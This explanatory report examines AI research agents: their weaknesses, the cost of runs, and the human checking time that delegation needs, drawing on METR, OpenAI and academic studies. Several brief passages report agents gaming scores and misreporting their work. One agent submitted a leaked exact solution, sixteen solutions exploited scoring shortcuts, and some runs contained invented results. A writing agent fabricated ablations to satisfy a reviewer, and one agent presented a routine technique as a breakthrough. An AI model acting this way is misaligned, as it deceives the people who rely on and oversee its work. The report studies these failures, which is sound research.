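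**Agents also tend to adapt known methods rather than invent new ones.** In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and training small models. Each model tried each task three times, and a program scored the results. Of the 252 best solutions, 111 stacked several established techniques on top of a standard approach. Only three were new, and even those used familiar parts. One predicted the next frame of a video mainly from how things in the picture were already moving.

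Li and colleagues rechecked only the solutions that a model had classified as new, so they may have missed some inventions. The tasks also had deadlines of 2 to 12 hours and rewarded any method that worked, so even an inventive engineer might have used known techniques. But some agents apparently mistake known techniques for new ones, which leaves them little reason to keep looking. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of shrinking the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

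### Losing approaches and wasted time

Sticking with a failed approach, polishing a mediocre one and stopping too early accounted for only about 3 percent of the failures recorded in Fei and colleagues' runs. But those runs were short, whereas the two agents in the shadow evaluations had six days and neither started over.

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's own history holds it back. About halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with its current solution but without its notes, earlier context or code comments. They compared its next version with that of the agent that had kept everything. For six of the seven models, keeping the history helped, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In fewer cases, the agent carried a wrong conclusion forward or stayed near a mediocre solution.

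Restarting an agent every few hours would therefore probably hurt more often than it helped, at least on tasks with a score. But the experiment covered only the next version, and a fresh agent might start more slowly and still end up with something better.

Agents also spend their effort in the wrong places. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent had to estimate hidden physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average improvement over a reference method. Five problems scored between −2.4 and 0.9, and the sixth scored −12.1. The agent identified the sixth as its main weakness, but after one failed attempt to improve it, the agent went back to a problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, whereas closing a tenth of the sixth problem's gap to the reference would have raised it by 0.2.

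*Automating ML for Science* found that agents often left GPUs idle, partly because they ran experiments one at a time when they could have run them in parallel. This and the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations are fairly good evidence that agents manage resources badly.

### Experiments that nobody can undo

Poor planning should matter more when each experiment is slow and final. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a year in a greenhouse with four compartments. Each crop takes 180 days, and once a crop has started, the agent can destroy it but cannot change its growing conditions. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of conditions, such as temperature and hours of light, and a program calculates the profit they would earn in weather the agent has not seen.

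Three low-cost models each ran the greenhouse at 48 simulated sites. In at least 94 percent of their runs, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so measurements taken during the season never affected the next planting. Their recommendations earned €28.02 to €29.62 per square meter. A standard grower's setting earned €29.34 without any experiments, and a conventional optimization program earned €33.62.

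Waiting for the harvest probably wasn't what cost the agents money, although it looks like the obvious mistake. The optimization program planted mid-season and used the measurements, but it did no better than it did without them. The agents' reading of their results wasn't the main problem either, because other methods using the same evidence did not make significantly better recommendations.

About half of the gap existed at the start, and the rest came from the models' less effective search. The optimization program began with the standard grower's setting, while the models had to guess, and their first guesses earned only €25.36 to €28.35. In a pilot, an earlier optimization program without this built-in knowledge earned €7.30 less than the standard setting. The models' poor results are therefore partly due to missing information, which a person could have added to the brief in one line.

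Ding and Feng did not test that, and stronger models might not need the help. The gap also depends on the simulation. When they assumed that more heat passes between neighboring greenhouses, the gap shrank to about €2 or less, and one model matched the program.

### What a better brief can fix

The greenhouse models lacked a fact that any grower would know. The agent that advised on selling a condo didn't mention the tax deadline because the client had not said what she was really trying to achieve. In both cases, a person could have added the missing information to the brief in one sentence.

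Agents also fail when the requirements are explicit. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had the full list of conditions, but none of their 135 papers met them all. Clear targets create new ways to fail. On one of Fei and colleagues' tasks with a number to beat, the agent was supposed to learn to solve certain equations from examples. The task's documentation happened to include the exact solution to one equation, so the agent submitted that and never opened the training data.

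Newer models may need less explanation, but the accounts conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's own model as filling in routine gaps and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that that model's successor solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

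### Training on what a program can check

If developers mostly reward answers that a program or another model can score, one would expect a model like the one Mowshowitz describes. Other evidence is consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on general tests of agents but scored near chance on *TASTE*. Of Li and colleagues' 252 solutions, 16 exploited a shortcut in the scoring, more than five times the number that were new. But neither study compares two versions of the same model trained with different rewards. The larger models in *RTASTE* also proposed better experiments than the smaller ones, so some research judgment may improve with general ability.

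Developers could instead train agents on reviewers' verdicts, since models can learn part of what experts value. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports on a fairly small model trained on scientists' preferences between research ideas. In biology, its choice of the more novel idea matched the scientist's 69 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the best of three leading general-purpose models used as judges.

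Without such training, a model may give poor verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals and conference reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke summarizes the result as a strong bias toward approval. Training an agent on such verdicts would reward unsound plans.

Agents already find many of their own faults without repairing them, so training has to reward the repair. If the reviewer reads only the finished paper, training on its verdicts could instead teach agents to hide faults they now admit. The building-energy agent, for example, could most easily get a better verdict by deleting the sentence that calls its finding uninterpretable. Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent took a similar shortcut when it invented ablations to satisfy a reviewer.

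A better reward would depend on what the agent does after it receives criticism. The reviewer would need access to the files, and someone would have to rerun the corrected experiment to confirm the fault was gone. This would take much more work than scoring a paper, and it still would not show whether the question was worth asking.

### Models, scaffolds or briefs?

Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds, because the same ones appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But they ran each model in only one scaffold, so they cannot clearly separate the two. Li and colleagues ran three models in up to three scaffolds each. Changing the scaffold moved the best score of three attempts by at most 0.035 and raised the average by up to 0.055. A different scaffold made the models more consistent but hardly improved their best work.

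Better models should help most if agents stop short because they judge poorly or fail to think of alternatives, since a scaffold cannot check an idea that the agent never had. They should also make fewer of the errors that build on one another. Some faults depend heavily on the model. Fei and colleagues' judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims, however, were about equally common in all eight combinations. If training on checkable tasks is the cause, judgment will keep lagging until developers change what they reward.

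Better scaffolds should help if agents ignore faults they have already found, lose track of their budget or leave machines idle. They can also get an agent to abandon an approach that isn't working. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold over four rounds. The new version protected the best result so far and regularly prompted the agent to check whether it had stopped making progress. On one task, the agent then switched to a faster programming language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but there was no clear gain on other kinds of task.

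**Longer briefs** should help only when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as the standard greenhouse setting or the reason for the question. What the brief rules out may matter more than its length. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes trials on chip-design algorithms in which people specified what would count as a result, left the method open and sent weak work back. They also told agents that the goal was achievable, so that the agents would not settle for explaining why the problem was hard. One agent in the shadow evaluations settled for that after rejecting its six ideas. Telling an agent that the goal is achievable is risky if it turns out to be impossible, because the agent then has no honest way to finish.

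## What does a run cost, and what does a small budget buy?

The cost of a run comes from the tokens the model reads and writes, the computing time for its experiments, and the attempts that fail. Which of these is largest depends on the job. An agent that fixes bugs doesn't train models, so almost all of its cost is tokens. When METR tested agents on a model-training contest, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

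Failed attempts add to both of the other parts of the cost. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds one time in four, each success costs $80 on average, even if checking is free. Failures can also cost more than successes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 issues that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. One likely reason is that agents can't tell when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep rereading and retrying.

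### Paying for the same text again

Because the scaffold resends the whole record at each step, the cost grows faster than the run. If every step adds *c* tokens, then after *n* steps the model has read:

> total tokens read = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the tokens. Caching makes the repeated text much cheaper. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output.

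The table applies those prices to a hypothetical run in which each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 200. In the last row, whenever the record reaches 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces it with a 10,000-token summary.

| | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $1,006 | $4,012 |
| Caching | $58 | $216 |
| Caching and compaction | $21 | $43 |

Caching cuts the bill by about 95 percent, but the cost still grows almost fourfold when the run doubles in length. Compaction limits how much the model rereads at each step, so doubling the length only doubles the cost. Even with caching, rereading accounts for $50 of the $58. Bai and colleagues also found that cached text was the largest cost at every stage of real runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

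Subagents can also limit the growth, because each starts with a short record. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), agents that could hand work to copies of themselves used far fewer tokens than single agents on one set of long tasks. On two other sets, the delegating agents used more tokens because they had learned more laborious strategies.

Measured savings from caching vary. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from three companies on long tasks and found significant savings for all four. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), caching cut the cost of running Claude Sonnet agents by only 35 to 40 percent. The researchers had not optimized their caching, and their agents probably had less to reread than an agent on a 500-step run.

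Caches also expire, and an experiment can easily outlast them. In Bai and colleagues' study, the cheapest caching option for Claude kept text for five minutes. Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token record waits for 24 training runs of 25 minutes each, and its cache expires during each one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, rereading the record after every run would cost about $38 in total, compared with $2 if the cache had lasted.

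The cost of a run is also hard to predict. The most expensive of four runs on the same issue typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Bai and colleagues asked the agents to predict their own token use. The predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best), and every model's were too low, so a firm spending limit is safer than relying on the agent's estimate.

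### When a person becomes the cheaper choice

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare the cost of an agent with that of a person. An agent's **expenditure horizon** is the budget at which the agent and a person would improve a score equally if each spent that amount. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the person does better on larger ones. The measure assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do.

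METR tried it on the version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training time on eight H100 chips instead of training steps. In two years, people and a few agents have cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make progress. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the record's code and discussion. Its estimates were too low for those six, so METR scaled its estimates up and got about 16 hours for each 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

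METR ran six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days, with constant access to 32 chips. The scaffold prompted the agents to continue when they tried to stop early. METR then did at least 40 reruns of every solution that an agent reported as progress.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, and made training about 1.5 percent faster. GPT-5.5 came second, at $2,300, with a speedup of about 1 percent. At METR's rate, a person would have achieved the same speedup as Opus 4.8 for about $3,750, so by the end of a $10,000 run the agent was much more expensive.

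The contest's maintainer would accept about 70 percent of the two models' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model found by studying the timing of each training step. He rejected tricks that fit the contest's target too closely, such as stopping as soon as the loss reaches it. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", in his words, and less useful for training other models.

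The horizon depends heavily on the price of human progress, which METR knows only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost could well be above $2,500. One contributor spent another 500 hours thinking and talking about the contest, and he did not assign those hours to any record. Spread over his 18 records, they come to about 28 hours each, more than the 24-hour average the two contributors reported for the six records.

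METR also thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, but argues that spending less on them would not change the horizon much. If an agent finds its improvements early and then stalls, its horizon is roughly its total improvement multiplied by the human price. This argument holds at $2,500. At $1,000, the same reasoning would give Opus 4.8 a horizon of about $1,500 instead of $120, so cheaper experiments could make a large difference.

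Some of the other caveats would bias the result in opposite directions. Agents had already contributed to the starting record, which leaves less for new ones to find. Developers may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are. METR tested agents only on their own, though a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The test also covered only one problem, with a score that anyone can check cheaply.

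**The expenditure horizon measures something different from the time horizon.** The time horizon is based on pass-or-fail tasks and excludes the cost of experiments, while the expenditure horizon is based on a score that can keep rising and includes all spending. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, but that figure isn't comparable to a 27-hour time horizon. If agents ever beat people at every budget, the agent and human curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

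The Decoder notes that METR's figures leave out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and newer models have come out since. Fable 5 made much more progress than Opus 4.8 on the step-counting version of the contest, though in a longer run, so current models probably have longer expenditure horizons.

### What runs at different prices produced

Few developers publish the full cost of a run, but the cost of a night of *autoresearch* can be roughly estimated. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session on one H100 that improved the score by 2.8 percent. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the chip would cost about $32. VentureBeat reports a night with 126 experiments. If the agent takes four steps per experiment, the roughly 500 steps would add around $21 in tokens with caching and compaction.

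| Run | Cost | Result | Could anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist, 2024 | About $15 a paper, according to its developers | A complete paper, starting from code that a person supplied | As a first draft |
| A night of *autoresearch*, March 2026 | About $50 (estimate) | A 2.8% better score | Yes, for that model and chip |
| Opus 4.7 rebuilding gotree, 2026 | $251 | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed | Probably, for most purposes |
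| Opus 4.8 on the unpublished question about tables, 2026 | About $1,200 in tokens, plus GPUs | A paper claiming that no alarm could work | No, "strong reject" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the same question, 2026 | $3,000 | A paper with underpowered experiments | No, it contributed nothing new |
| Opus 4.8 on the speedrun, July 2026 | Up to $10,000 | Training 1.5% faster | About 60% of the speedup |

The two cheapest useful results came from jobs with an automatic score. The gotree rebuild was a particularly good bargain, since Epoch AI estimates it would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $12,000 to $102,000 at METR's hourly rate. On the open question, spending two and a half times as much produced another unusable paper.

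People with little money can still do well on the speedrun. One contributor METR interviewed spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, or about $170 each. The agents had 32 chips but little idea what to look for, while he mostly ran one experiment at a time on a single chip and relied on studying the trained model for odd patterns.

### Prices fall, but the best models stay expensive

The price of a fixed level of performance is falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate.

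Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It no longer considers that estimate ideal evidence, partly because it leaves out models that reason at length before they answer. The price of reliable work on a real job may also be falling more slowly than the newer figure suggests, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle.

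The latest drop in cost was even faster. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first on that index ten weeks earlier. This is one comparison between two models from the same company, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it. But someone with a small budget can often pay far less by waiting a few months.

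Some new top-end models cost more to run than their predecessors because they work longer. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.5 on an earlier version of the index, and that the cost of running the full set of tests rose from $1,510 to $2,486. Ord argues that this added cost will last, because current training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for on every task. Epoch AI agrees that the first model to manage a task may be expensive, but expects the cost to fall quickly afterwards. In its example, a job that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold each year.

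Since then, some developers have made their models use fewer tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a task on the general index cost only about 60 percent more because Astra used fewer of them. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, and the difference in cost shrank to about 15 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 matched Astra's general score but used almost three times as many output tokens and cost $7.63 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. How long a model works depends partly on its design, so price per task is a better comparison for buyers than price per token.

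### When more money helps

The simplest way to spend a larger budget is to run the agent on the same task several times. If each independent attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67 percent with five attempts, 89 percent with ten and 96 percent with fifteen. Someone who stops at the first success needs five attempts on average. In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because agents tend to fail some tasks every time, as they did in FrontierPhysics.

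These figures also give only the chance that a good result *exists* among the attempts. Someone who picks one of the ten drafts at random still has a 20 percent chance of a good one. Suppose instead that a reviewer accepts every good draft and wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the bad ones. Then:

> share of accepted drafts that are good = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so the share of accepted drafts that are good is the same whether the agent writes ten drafts or a thousand. If *f* is 5 percent, 83 percent of the accepted drafts are good. The automated reviewer that scored ResearchArena's papers in effect accepted 52 percent of the papers that a conference had rejected. If *f* were 52 percent, only 32 percent of the accepted drafts would be good.

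Letting a run continue can improve the result when the agent can measure its progress. In METR's test, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000 but cost twice as much. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had the same score to measure progress but gained nothing, so a score helps only if the model can still come up with new ideas.

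Extra spending has helped less where the agent can't see the score. Bai and colleagues ranked each agent's four runs on an issue by cost. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off, while agents in the costlier runs reopened and re-edited the same files more often. But the budgets were not assigned, so a run may have cost more because it was already going badly. The result is a good reason to restart an agent that keeps going over the same files, but it does not show that a larger budget is useless. In ResearchArena, more computing power did not raise the average score of Codex's papers either.

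The overnight brief about short texts comes with one GPU and $100. Tokens are unlikely to be the limit, since a 500-step agent run would use about $21 of them. GPU time is scarcer, because the final comparison alone takes the whole night. If the person allowed it, renting a second GPU for ten hours would cost about $30 and allow 24 tuning runs, enough to try 12 learning rates on each of the two models. That would leave nearly $50 for a second agent to check the code and logs.

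## How much human attention does a run need?

An agent working on the overnight brief about short texts would use roughly $25 of tokens. In the morning, the person who wrote the brief has to read the report, look through the code and logs, and decide whether to believe the answer. Their time can easily cost more than the run.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose that writing the brief takes *s* hours, checking an attempt takes *r* hours, and an attempt is acceptable with probability *p*. Whenever an attempt fails the check, the person has the agent try again. If the attempts are independent, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get an acceptable one, so:

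> expected human time = *s* + *r*/*p*

If the person would need *T* hours to do the work alone, delegating saves time only when *s* + *r*/*p* is less than *T*. Rearranging gives a limit on how long a check can take:

> *r* < *p* × (*T* − *s*)

The short-texts job would take a skilled person 16 hours. Suppose the brief takes half an hour to write and half of all attempts are acceptable. (The acceptance rate can't be taken from METR's time horizons, because they come from tasks with checkable answers.) Delegating then saves time on average if checking each attempt takes less than 7.75 hours. If each check takes three hours, the person spends an average of 6.5 hours, with half an hour on the brief and six hours checking two attempts.

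At $60 an hour, 6.5 hours of work costs $390. Two attempts at $25 each add $50, for a total of $440. Doing the job alone would cost $960. The agent accounts for only 11 percent of the $440, so a cheaper agent helps less than a quicker check or a better first attempt:

| Change | Human time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 hours | $440 |
| The agent costs nothing | 6.5 hours | $390 |
| A check takes two hours instead of three | 4.5 hours | $320 |
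| 75% of attempts are acceptable instead of 50% | 4.5 hours | $303 |

Spending an extra hour on the brief can also save the person time overall, as long as it raises the chance of an acceptable attempt from 50 percent to more than 60 percent.

Short jobs leave much less time for checking. If a job would take a person 30 minutes and describing it takes 10, the check has to take less than 18 minutes for delegating it to save time, even with a 90 percent chance of success.

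### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the checker makes no mistakes, and that every check takes the same amount of time. None of these assumptions is quite true. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other numbers from the short-texts example.

| Situation | Expected human time |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 6.5 hours |
| The agent always succeeds on half of such jobs and always fails on the rest; the person takes over after one failure | 11.5 hours |
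| The same, but the person takes over after three failures | 14.5 hours |
| The checker accepts one in five bad drafts | 5.5 hours, but one accepted draft in six is bad |
| The person can reject a bad draft in half an hour | 4 hours |
| The person also spends an hour helping during each attempt | 8.5 hours |

Agents fail some tasks on every attempt, as they did on METR's tasks and in FrontierPhysics, but the first attempt is still worthwhile. If the person tries the agent once and then takes over, the limit on checking time is *p* × *T* − *s*, or 7.5 hours, which is hardly lower than before. But the expected saving drops from 9.5 hours to 4.5, and each further attempt at a task the agent can't do takes another three hours, so the saving is gone after four failures. Someone who can't tell whether a failure was bad luck is probably better off changing the brief or taking over than running the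 same brief again.

A careless checker accepts some bad drafts, so each job needs fewer attempts. In the example, this saves an hour per job, but one accepted draft in six is bad. Careless checking therefore loses time overall if relying on a bad result wastes more than six hours on average. A bad result would waste far more than that if it decided how a company trains its next model.

A person can reject an obviously bad draft in minutes, for example if the code crashes or the report has no results. A misleading write-up takes longer, because the person has to go through the logs to find out that, say, the agent reported only its best run.

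A person can also repair a draft instead of rejecting it. In the example, another round of attempts takes six hours of checking on average, so repair is the better choice if it takes less time than that. METR estimated that the code in its 2025 study needed less than an hour of repair on average. A badly designed experiment is harder to repair because the person may have to run it again.

### Checking along the way

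The person can check the work at each stage instead of waiting for the final report. Suppose the short-texts job has three equally difficult stages: the plan, the experiments and the report. If each has about a 79 percent chance of being acceptable, all three are acceptable half the time, as before. Each check takes an hour, and the agent redoes only the stage that failed. The expected human time is then about 4.3 hours instead of 6.5. But someone has to be available when each stage ends. If the agent finishes its plan at midnight, it either waits until morning or carries on without approval.

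*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of running a system that takes a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a report. In autonomous mode, nobody helps after the start. In co-pilot mode, a person reviews the output of each stage and either approves it or sends it back with notes.

Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers, which had human guidance, an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for autonomous papers from the same model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Accepted papers at NeurIPS averaged 5.85. Guidance seems to have made the papers more competent but not more important. On four-point scales, it raised the scores for quality by 0.75 and soundness by 0.48, but contribution rose by only 0.03 and significance fell by 0.05.

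The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers in co-pilot mode chose some of their own topics, while the autonomous papers all answered one of five set questions. The model is also very old. Some participants complained that they couldn't get the agents to do exactly what they had in mind, and current models probably follow instructions better.

*Agent Laboratory* also tested whether a model could do the checking. Its automated reviewers gave the autonomous papers 6.1 out of 10 on average, 2.3 points more than the human reviewers did. The automated score would have put these papers above the average accepted one.

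### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The best data on how much attention agents need in practice come from OpenAI, which measures how its own staff use them. It published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second report with the same main title in November. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build its computing systems.

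At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. Until June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. The increase since then has been steep. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026):

| | Mid-August | October |
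|---|---|---|
| Agent running time per researcher workday | 3.1 workdays | 5.7 workdays |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar figures are based on the token prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they overstate what the company itself pays. EconoTimes reports that the median rose 62 percent between September and October. OpenAI says more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and scaffolds behave could all have contributed.

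At these prices, the agents now cost more than human labor. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 a day, twice the cost of eight hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. An outside customer who had to pay that much would presumably be more selective about what to delegate.

**Agent-workdays measure running time, not output.** One agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays amount to 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, including time from subagents and agents that run in parallel. Eight agents that each spend an hour failing to fix the same bug add a full agent-workday. The figure can also understate what agents do, since they are often several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

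The short-texts example happens to have the same ratio. The agent worked for two ten-hour nights and the person for 6.5 hours, or 3.1 agent-hours per human hour, although the person rejected half of the agent's work. If only a quarter of the attempts were acceptable, the agent would run for 40 hours and the person would spend 12.5 hours, so the worse agent would raise the ratio to 3.2.

Running time limits how much a researcher can supervise their agents. In October, a researcher whose agents ran for a combined 5.7 workdays in an eight-hour day had at most 10.5 minutes of attention for each agent-hour, even if they did nothing else. In August, the limit was about 19 minutes. A ten-hour run in October could therefore get at most an hour and three-quarters of a researcher's time, well under the three hours of checking in the short-texts example. Many of the running hours come from subagents,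 whose work the main agent can check, and many tasks are much easier to check than a research report. But researchers may also be checking less. The reports don't show which explanation matters more.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete a task without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need. The last two columns of the table apply the delegation formula to the middle of each range, assuming that writing the brief takes 15 minutes:

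| Human time for the task | Success in March | Success in October | Longest worthwhile check, March | Longest worthwhile check, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 38 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 45 minutes | 121 minutes |

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but these can still be better to delegate because a success saves more time. In October, a researcher could spend two hours checking a six-hour task and still break even, though whether two hours is enough for a proper check depends on the task.

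The rates count only unassisted successes, and help makes a large difference. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. That figure doesn't measure how much attention the interventions took. Someone might spend seconds telling an agent where to find a file, or an afternoon working out why its results look strange.

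In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction still seems essential. In October, agents working alone failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

**Success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to delegate.** From August 1 to October 18, agents working alone succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, in equal numbers, the overall success rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring then grew to four-fifths of the total,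 the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents.

The choices could also hide progress, because researchers who come to trust their agents may hand over harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task are in the same group even if one is harder. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they assigned, so better agents may not account for all of the rise since March. The rates are also weak evidence of how agents would do on tasks that nobody delegated, many of which researchers probably kept back because they expected the agent to fail.

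For the success rates in the earlier September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain ones. If uncertain outcomes are more common in open-ended work, the rates mostly describe tasks with a clear answer. OpenAI used an updated method in November, so the September and November rates are not directly comparable.

The agents mostly did support work. In January, their largest use was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring had also grown considerably, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output. Some of the time saved was colleagues' time. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them.

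The number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI's available computing power had grown a lot too, so agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep using the best agents. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. The Rundown AI also reports that people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research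 judgment.

### Do people save as much time as they think?

The best-known evidence for such misjudgment comes from early 2025, before most developers had agents that could work alone for long. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers. Each developer listed real tasks from a large open-source project they knew well and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The trial then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability.

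The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code.

Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. At those rates, a task that took an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

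The measured slowdown, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, is now out of date because the tools have since improved greatly. The setting was also hard for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were already fast (a small *T* in the delegation formula), and the projects had very strict standards, so the AI's output needed careful checking (a large *r*). The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured may last longer. Anyone who decides whether to delegate by guessing *T* and *r* could make the same mistake.

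METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. As METR (2026) reported in February, the results pointed towards a speedup:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

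Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

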